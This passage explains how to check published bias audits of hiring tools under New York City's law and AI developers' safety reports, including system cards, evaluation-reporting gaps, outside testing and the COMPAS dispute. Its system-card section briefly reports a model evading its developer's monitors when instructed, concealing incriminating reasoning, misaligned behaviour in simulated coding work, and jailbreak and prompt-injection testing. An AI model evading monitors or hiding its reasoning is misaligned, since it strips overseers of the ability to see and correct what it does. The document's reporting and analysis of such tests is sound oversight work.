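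The team copied the results into a single dataset, checked every entry against the original, and released the data and code. In some of the published tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding could explain only some of these mismatches. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the city's definition requires. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which sometimes combined data in a way that made a group without the highest rate the point of comparison.

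At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. Fair tools can also produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools are biased. An audit with every required category reports 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations, and some of those groups are small. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, and the top group's rate is also 50%, a group of 50 people will have a ratio below 0.8 about 6% of the time.

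This also helps explain an earlier result that seems to point the other way. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) collected 13 distinct audit reports and found that only nine of 386 ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8. They counted low ratios, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one. If an audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, roughly 40% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

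In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. In 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for, but employers do not have to disclose that. The most serious gap was in the applicants' demographic data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, applicants whose sex or race was unknown far outnumbered the rest.

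### How far missing data could move a ratio

The published counts are enough to calculate how much the unknown applicants could matter. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that the audit left out *x* applicants of unknown race. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one:

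s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the top group's rate gives bounds for the impact ratio. Take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, and a top group with a rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. With 50 unknown applicants, the bounds are:

lowest ratio = (45 / 150) / 0.50 = 0.6

highest ratio = (95 / 150) / 0.50 ≈ 1.27

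At the upper bound, the group's rate is 0.63, which is higher than the top group's 0.50. Under the city's definition, the former top group would then be compared with this group and have a ratio of 0.50 / 0.63, or about 0.79. So a reported ratio of 0.9 is compatible with adverse impact against either group.

Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown. The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. These bounds are deliberately extreme because they put every unknown applicant in one group and leave the other groups' rates unchanged. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a fifth of the known applicants, ten of the 50 unknown ones would belong to it, and its ratio would be between 0.82 and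 1.0. Under this milder assumption, 28% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption holds in practice, because research on demographic data in employment suggests that people who withhold it differ from those who give it. Each percentage is the share of ratios for which the published data cannot rule out an adverse impact, not an estimate of how many tools have one.

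The size of the group matters as much as the number of unknowns. The city's sample tables leave out 250 people. If all of them were women the tool had rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If they were all rejected Black applicants, a group with only 390 people in the tables, that group's ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report selection rates for people whose demographics are unknown, which would narrow the range. If the audit in the first example stated that the tool had selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, the group could have gained at most 30 rejections or 20 selections. With the top group's rate still at 50%, the range would shrink from 0.6–1.27 to 0.69–1.08 without any applicant having to reveal more.

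### Figures that may not describe the employer's own use

An employer may post an audit based on data pooled from several employers, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a large employer uses a tool to select 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The small employer's ratio is 0.6, but it may post the pooled ratio of 0.96.

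Gerchick and colleagues found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all seem to have posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools, and DCI conducted all of those audits. The city's explanation of its rule allows several employers to rely on the same audit if they supply their data, so identical tables may be lawful. Wright and colleagues, who also found duplicates, argue instead that each employer has to publish a unique report because its own data must be in the pool. The tables often do not show how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted them.

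The scoring rate can also hide a problem because it measures the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

An employer may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. The summary must then explain how the auditor obtained it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With random scores, about half of every group scores above the median, so in a large sample all the ratios are close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

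Other test data come from the firm that owns the tool. HackerRank (2024), which sells skills tests for job applicants, published an audit of its software that examines webcam images for signs of cheating, such as a missing face. HackerRank ran the bias test itself on a public collection of face photographs, so the figures are self-reported despite the audit. The auditor, BABL AI, inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff, observed some of the analysis, and passed HackerRank's testing on every criterion.

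Every group in HackerRank's table has a selection rate of 1.000, which means the software flagged almost none of the photographs. Pictures collected because they show faces are an easy test for a face detector, and they may differ a good deal from webcam images taken in a dim room. HackerRank writes that it used 100 images per category, but the table shows at least 2,000 in each group and 28,000 in total, and HackerRank doesn't explain the difference. BABL AI's letter warns that the amount and quality of the data were limited, and the report states that the audit did not certify the system as free of bias.

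### What auditors could see

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners about how they carried out these audits. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors said that some vendors resisted sharing it and that nondisclosure agreements blocked access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data.

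The city gives little guidance on which applicants to include. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditors said they would never do so. Another recalled clients who supplied little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. These clients resemble the vendor in the previous section that stops testing once the results look good. If clients offer more data only after a bad result, the published ratios will be too favourable on average, even when every auditor is honest.

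Some auditors also described guessing missing demographics, which the city forbids according to Groves and colleagues. They inferred sex and ethnicity from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. Guessing lowers the published count of applicants with unknown demographics, which makes the bounds calculated from that count too narrow.

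Auditors disagreed about how close they should be to their clients. Some wouldn't give advice because they thought an independent auditor should only assess. Others said they had to help clients improve their records before a proper audit was possible. Groves and colleagues also heard that another department in the same company had done some early audits, although the city's rule disqualifies anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

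The interviewees did see benefits. They said the audits left companies with a single document about their AI system, which helped staff see that they could properly have a say in how the company developed and used AI. Most supported the law's aims but doubted that it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

### Audits that employers did not post

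Studies of published audits miss the audits that employers did not publish. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and, from 13, notices telling applicants about the tools. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

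A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody can calculate what share of covered employers comply, because there is no way to know how many employers the law covers.

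Some evidence suggests that employers publish audits selectively. Several audit firms told Wright and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios did. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool. The researchers say that their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

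An employer may have a rational motive for not publishing an audit. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes a bad result in good faith. A lawyer might well advise a client that the fine is the smaller risk, especially if the client is unlikely to be fined.

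### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

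According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and so has an interest in the subject. The 17 cases are potential violations, and DCWP did not agree to investigate all of them fully. Even so, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the posted summaries contain more checkable information than the regulator was using.

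DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, to consult the city's technology office, and to use demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, which is a serious limit because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, let alone whether it was properly audited.

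### What released records would reveal

If auditors also had to release one row of data per applicant, with the person's group, the tool's score and the decision but no name, outsiders could find several faults that don't show up in the posted summaries.

| Fault | Does the posted summary reveal it? | Would applicant-level records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that do not match the counts | Yes | Yes |
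| A disparity at one employer, hidden in pooled data | No | Yes, if each row identifies the employer |
| A disparity at the employer's real cut-off | Not if it gives only median-based rates | Yes, if the employer also discloses the cut-off |
| Guessed sex or race | Only if the auditor admits it | Yes, if each row gives the source of the label |
| Hand-picked applicants | No | Only by comparison with the employer's full list |
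| Scores that the tool never produced | Only if the auditor admits it | Not reliably, without a re-run of the tool |
| An audit that nobody posted | No | No |

Records would show how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool selected, and so allow the tighter bounds, although they could not fill in the missing race or sex. Releasing real applicants' records reduces their privacy, particularly in small groups. This is hardly a concern in a case like HackerRank's, because the photographs were already public. The company could publish a list of the images it used and the software's output for each.

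Some research on hiring audits already meets a higher standard. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes a way to test individual hiring decisions for bias, comes with scripts that regenerate every number in the paper from public datasets and a fixed random seed. This is harder for an employer, which would have to publish details that applicants gave to get a job.

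### The case for a central archive

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. They began saving permanent copies, but still lost one report, which its publisher removed before they had checked their data against it. They found 25 reports from 2023, but found 2024 successors for only 13 of them. A reader can't tell whether the other employers stopped using the tools, moved the page or skipped the audit.

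They propose that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on one public page. Each audit would be machine-readable and state the tool's version and the dates of the data. Both Groves and colleagues and Wright and colleagues also call for a common repository. A repository would stop employers from replacing old results unnoticed, make duplicates easy to find, and let readers compare the same tool across employers and years. It would also help the regulator, DCWP, which drew the 32 companies in its review from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

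An archive of whatever employers choose to file would still suffer from selective reporting. Gerchick and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employers to register a compliant audit before they start using a tool. The agency would then have a list to check against, much as the FDA has for drug trials. An employer found using an unregistered tool could not excuse the missing audit by saying it had misplaced the web page.

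Employers have reason to worry about a searchable archive, which would make it easier to find firms to sue. The ratios are also a crude measure and can fall below 0.8 by chance. Some employers might stop using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some in New York were already avoiding them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether applicants benefit from this, because nobody has to publish selection rates for the human recruiters who replace the tools.

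Registration would also fail if employers could still decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. Wright and colleagues would prevent this by covering any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give that result.

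## What can a reader check in AI developers' safety reports?

New York specifies what an employer's audit summary must contain, but AI developers mostly decide how to report their own safety tests. They usually publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has chapters on the model's training data, its use inside the company, its capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and the safeguards against misuse.

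A card can also cover more than one system. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A refusal rate for one is weak evidence about the other, so readers have to check which configuration each figure is for.

### The figures in one system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, alongside Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model. Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own risk policy. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

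Some of the card's tests use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Others use *prompt injections*, such as malicious instructions placed in web pages or other material the model reads. The table shows which of five figures from the card come from tests that an outsider could re-run.

| What the figure measures | What a re-run would need | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
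| Quality of answers about health (HealthBench) | Test conversations, scoring rubrics and settings | Mostly, because OpenAI released the original conversations and rubrics in 2025 |
| Safe responses to difficult prompts based on real use | The prompts, and the model without its production safeguards | No |
| Refusals of a fixed set of jailbreaks | The prompts, and the model without its production safeguards | No |
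| Resistance to prompt injection | OpenAI's automated attacker | No, although OpenAI also ran a test with an outside firm, Gray Swan |
| Misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work | More than 54,000 internal tasks and the monitor that flags bad behaviour | No |

OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the tests. During the 19 days before that, anyone with access to Astra could in principle have noticed the error by re-running the test, which outsiders can't do when a test's prompts are private.

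OpenAI built its set of difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also ran these tests without the extra safeguards in ChatGPT. An outsider who tried similar prompts on ChatGPT would be testing a different system, so a lower error rate would not contradict OpenAI's.

The comparison on the fixed set of jailbreaks favours the new model because OpenAI instructed its automated attackers to get past earlier models. OpenAI says that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. As an extreme example, suppose an old and a new model each fall for 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If the testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer. A model may also have learned a particular attacker's methods in training. OpenAI guards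 against this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data.

A reader can sometimes work out what a reported figure implies without access to the test. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds would therefore fall from 1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98% to 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%. The improvement is large, but a persistent attacker still has a fair chance. Real attempts are not independent, though, because attackers learn from their failures.

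The simulated coding work supports one of the card's broadest claims, that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But the card's overview gives this ratio without the counts, and a drop from 20 flags to 10 would be much weaker evidence than a drop from 2,000 to 1,000.

OpenAI also reports unfavourable results. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A developer has little reason to invent such results, so readers can give them more weight than favourable results that are just as hard to check. But they aren't evidence that the developer reported every test it ran.

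Outsiders can no longer test some of the systems that developers make claims about. In an update before Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since strengthened those safeguards, so an outsider repeating the test on the current product would be testing the new ones.

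OpenAI also revises the card after publication and keeps a public change log, which is how readers know about the HealthBench correction. According to the log, OpenAI removed a comparison chart on September 9 "to reduce confusion", and on September 22 it added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. A reader who wants to compare the current card with the original needs a saved copy, as with New York's hiring audits. OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with newer ones, because its policies, graders and test data change. Comparing figures across cards therefore does not give a reliable trend.

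### Missing settings in about 102,000 results

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 publicly reported test results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. As of June 4, 2026, the collection covered 5,816 language models and 635 benchmarks.

They checked whether each result came with the most basic settings needed to re-run the test. For an ordinary test, they required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, and the maximum length of a reply. If that maximum is too low, the model may be cut off before it reaches the answer. For tests of *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps, they also required the test harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

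The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the agent tests lacked both the plan and the limits.

This is a low standard, since a developer could report both basic settings and still leave readers unable to re-run the test. Reuel and colleagues did not require the random seed or the hardware, for example.

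Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did for the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where the collection had results from both. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of these settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6%.

Developers and outsiders tested the same models on the same benchmarks, which makes the comparison fairer, but part of the gap between them may come from how the results were added to the collection. Reuel and colleagues import many results from testing software that can record settings automatically. Outsiders may use that software more often, while a developer's score may come from a blog post. If the developer gave the temperature in a footnote, whoever entered the score may not have copied it.

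The 96.5% figure needs the same caution, because a field left blank in the collection may be filled in elsewhere, such as in a system card's appendix. Reuel and colleagues also describe their main source as a growing community repository rather than a complete census. The figure is good evidence that someone who looks up a score will seldom find its settings beside it, but weaker evidence that developers never disclosed them.

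Reuel and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark was documented, using 28 fields such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 (10.7%). But the tool that supplies most of this information had a matching record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a record and 11% complete for the rest. The median is therefore low mainly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no record.

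Results on a well-documented benchmark may still not be repeatable. The documentation for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, covered 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported on it were missing a basic setting needed to repeat them.

### How often two organisations report different scores

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the study, 98.2% had scores from only one party, so readers had no second result to compare. For the rest, the study gives two very different figures for how often scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. Such differences appeared in 7.2% of the pairs with several reports by one count, and in 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations (51.9%) by the other.

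Reuel and colleagues call these figures equivalent and do not explain the gap, but it apparently comes from the denominators. About 900 pairs, or 1.8% of the total, have several reports, and 7.2% of those is about 65. Each of the 181 groups contains scores from at least two organisations for one model on one measure of one benchmark. Each group belongs to a single pair, so at most 181 of the 900 pairs can have directly comparable scores. The other 700 or more seem to count as "not divergent" because they had no comparable scores. A pair can include several measures, which is how 94 divergent groups could fit into about 65 pairs.

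The 51.9% figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagreed. It may still be too high, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200 names. If the software treats two different benchmarks as one, a difference between their scores can be wrongly counted as a disagreement.

In one of the study's examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. In another example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Differences in settings can also change scores, so neither gap is evidence that anyone misreported a result.

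### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but AI developers tend to withhold the most material for the safety claims that justify releasing a model. They call this an "evidential inversion".

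Their argument depends on the distinction between descriptive claims, such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", and normative claims, such as "the model is safe enough to release". They treat a claim as normative if a paper uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a risk threshold has been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. They rate ordinary image-recognition results as highly reproducible, scores on capability benchmarks as moderately so and safety scores as low. They rate reports from *red teams*, who try to make a model misbehave, lower still, and conclusions about a model's overall risk lowest, at "near zero".

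They see this as a scientific failure as well as a lack of openness, because safety tests are easy to get wrong. They cite research showing that comparisons of attack success rates can depend more on how researchers measured success than on how good the attacks were. In another study, models could give deceptive answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. Without the prompts and the scoring method, outsiders cannot look for such errors.

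Vishwarupe and colleagues support their case with the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan and colleagues, which scores developers on what they disclose. By their account, the average score had fallen since the previous year to 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models. None adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its test data, which readers would need to judge contamination.

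The index measures disclosure in general, so an average of 40 does not mean that outsiders can check 40% of safety claims. It also does not compare consequential claims with trivial ones. The ranking from image recognition down to overall risk is the judgment of Vishwarupe and colleagues, based partly on the index. They did not measure how reproducibility changes as claims become more consequential.

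The Evaluation Cards study by Reuel and colleagues partly contradicts Vishwarupe and colleagues' ranking. It found that the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but just 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The missing settings also affected nearly every kind of result, so ordinary capability scores may be less reproducible than Vishwarupe and colleagues assume.

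However, the 0.8% figure does not mean that outsiders have checked developers' safety results. For 95.5% of the models with MMLU-Pro results, only outsiders reported a score, so there was no developer score to check. The collection also consists largely of benchmarks that many people can run, whereas the Astra card relies heavily on tests that only OpenAI has. For GPT-5, the developer-only results included FrontierMath, the problem set that OpenAI paid for.

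Vishwarupe and colleagues use a score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as an example of safety results that outsiders cannot repeat, but this example also works against their paper's argument. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because of poor reporting, not because of its subject. HarmBench's requests are public, so a developer that reports a score could make the test repeatable by adding the settings, the scoring method and the model version.

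Other tests are hard to publish because of their subject. A detailed test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, so some of the inversion would exist even if every developer wanted to be open. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and would allow confidential review of such tests. If even that is impossible, they would limit what the developer may claim.

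They also describe Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and CETaS, a research centre, published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Anthropic did run one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that it could be repeated.

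Outsiders can check some individual safety scores as easily as any other score. Broad conclusions such as "the risk is low" are harder to check because they combine many private tests with the developer's own judgment.

### What outside testers report

A developer can let outsiders test a model before its release, which gives readers a second account even if they cannot run the tests themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several configurations of that model. One had no biological safeguards, another kept the model's safety training but had the separate biological filters switched off, and others had the full safeguards of the public product.

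SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

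Outside safety tests can produce more than vague summaries, even on a highly consequential subject. SecureBio published a technical report with its full results, methods and limitations, including a finding that was unflattering to OpenAI. The public could not have found the weakness, because every version with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout.

Readers still cannot re-run the most important test because they do not have the early version or any version with the filters off. Their confidence in the result comes from two organisations' accounts, but SecureBio depended on OpenAI for access to the special configurations.

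Reporting of this quality is not yet standard. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that external assessments "remain limited and non-standardised". Staufer and colleagues likewise gave evaluation reports low scores for how well they described the tester's access. Developers also publish some outside results themselves. The contents list of OpenAI's Astra card, for example, includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Readers learn more if the tester also publishes its own report, as SecureBio did, because they can then see whether the developer left anything out. Some developers have gone further and given outside assessors an ongoing role inside the company.

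### What reporting templates can fix

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting AI tests. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting evaluations transparently. Audit Cards, a template by Staufer and colleagues, covers the circumstances of a test, such as the tester's access and resources. EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, is another reporting template, separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards.

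Reuel and colleagues judge that each of the three covers only part of what readers need, and that none stores the records of individual test runs. They also say that developers have seldom adopted such forms, which repeat material from system cards and take effort to fill in. Evaluation Cards therefore collects information automatically, but it can collect only what someone has published. The field for a link to a registered test plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

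Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a form organised around claims instead of tests. Researchers would list each safety claim in a paper, its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it and any source of uncertainty, such as changes to the model since the test. For the Astra card, the list would separate "Astra received half as many flags in this simulation" from "Astra is better aligned". Readers could then ask what else supports the broader claim.

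A template is most useful for exposing omissions. If the "temperature" field is blank, a reader knows to ask for that setting, and requiring an answer can stop a developer from misleading readers by leaving something out. If Meta had been required to state on a form whether the public could download the version of Llama 4 Maverick that earned its Chatbot Arena score, it would have had to write "no" or make a false statement that others could cite against it.

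However, a report can fill in every field of a template and still be false. A developer that invents a result, such as its chatbot refusing 450 of 500 harmful requests, can just as easily invent a version number, a temperature of 0 and a careful description of the scoring. That report would score higher on the template than an honest one that left out the temperature. Reuel and colleagues do not give grades or set a pass mark, citing the risk of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of a good test.

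Nor does a template prevent selective reporting, since a developer that tried 27 versions could fill in a perfect form for the best one.

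## What would releasing the code and data of an audit add?

A developer can fill in a reporting template with invented figures because outsiders cannot check the figures against the test itself. An audit package lets them do so, and each part of it helps them find different faults.

| Item in the package | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| One row for every applicant or test item, before any exclusions | Totals that do not match the published table, or people left out without a stated reason |
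| The source of each demographic label | Guessed sex or race |
| The code that chose the rows | A faulty rule for who enters the sample |
| Raw outputs, such as each applicant's score or each full reply | Blank replies counted as refusals, or a cut-off that flatters the tool |
| Scoring and analysis code | A wrong formula or a wrong comparison group |
| Test harness and settings, including prompts and random seeds | A result that appears only under unusual settings |
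| Version identifiers for the system and its filters | A test of a different system from the one on sale |
| A list of software libraries and their versions | A failed re-run that has an innocent technical cause |
| A description of every column in the data | Mislabelled or misread data |

Code is useful even when a report describes its method at length. Gundersen and colleagues encountered 20 kinds of problems when they tried to reproduce AI papers. The most common, with 12 cases, was an ambiguous description of how the original researchers had implemented a method or experiment.

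A package covers only the run it came from, so finding unreported runs still takes registration or an outside log.

### Checking the hiring example

Take the hiring tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose its vendor leaves out ten of the rejected women, publishes an impact ratio of 0.89, and releases the full package.

An outsider would start by recomputing the published figure, and would find the vendor's arithmetic correct.

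The outsider next restores the excluded applicants, ten women who had incomplete applications according to the package, and the ratio falls to 0.80. Leaving out incomplete applications may still be reasonable, so the outsider checks whether the vendor did the same for men. Suppose the vendor kept in eight rejected men whose applications were also incomplete. Excluding them too would leave 50 of 92 men and 40 of 90 women, for a ratio of 0.82. The published 0.89 therefore depends on treating men and women differently, which the vendor would find hard to justify.

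The raw scores then allow the outsider to try other thresholds. Suppose the tool ranks all 200 applicants as follows:

| Applicants advanced | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Top 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Top 90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Top 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |

An employer that interviews only 20 people should worry more about the first row than about the published ratio. But a critic who quoted only that row would also be reporting selectively, because it is the worst of four results. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least as wide as 13 to 7 would occur about 24 times in 100. It is fairer to publish the whole table and give most weight to the cut-off that the employer uses.

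These checks all rely on the vendor's rows, so they would not detect falsified ones. Suppose the tool really advanced only 33 women, for a ratio of 0.66, and the vendor recorded seven rejected women as advanced, bringing the total to 40. Someone with access to the same version of the tool could re-run it on 50 of the 200 applications, chosen at random, and would have an 87% chance of including at least one altered row. Re-running it on a random 20 of the 40 women recorded as advanced would raise the chance above 99%, because all seven altered rows are in that group.

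This assumes that the tool always gives the same application the same score, and that the package includes the applications themselves. Outsiders rarely have access to commercial hiring software, so an employer that bought the tool or a regulator would probably have to do the re-run.

### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS is software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested whether its scores were biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica then published its records and code, and supporters and critics of the software have been analyzing them ever since.

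ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters built their sample. They obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request, 11,757 of whom were scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Their main comparison used 7,214 people. They treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

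COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk (44.8%), against 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

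The newsroom's online repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, holds the records and code notebook behind these figures. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same records, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company used a different measure, which was how often people rated as higher risk went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own tables, this rate is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the rating meant about the same for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also reanalysed the records in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and concluded that the data did not support ProPublica's claims.

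Northpointe used smoothed curves to compare the software's accuracy for the two groups. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* objected that smoothing is wrong for scores that can only be whole numbers from 1 to 10, and that it had hidden differences between the groups. Anyone with the records could draw the curves with and without smoothing to check for such differences.

### Why both sides could be right

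*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they had measured different things that cannot both be equal when one group reoffends more often than the other. The reason is arithmetic. For each group, let *r* be the share of people who reoffend, *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the software rates as low risk. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates as higher risk is:

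false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45

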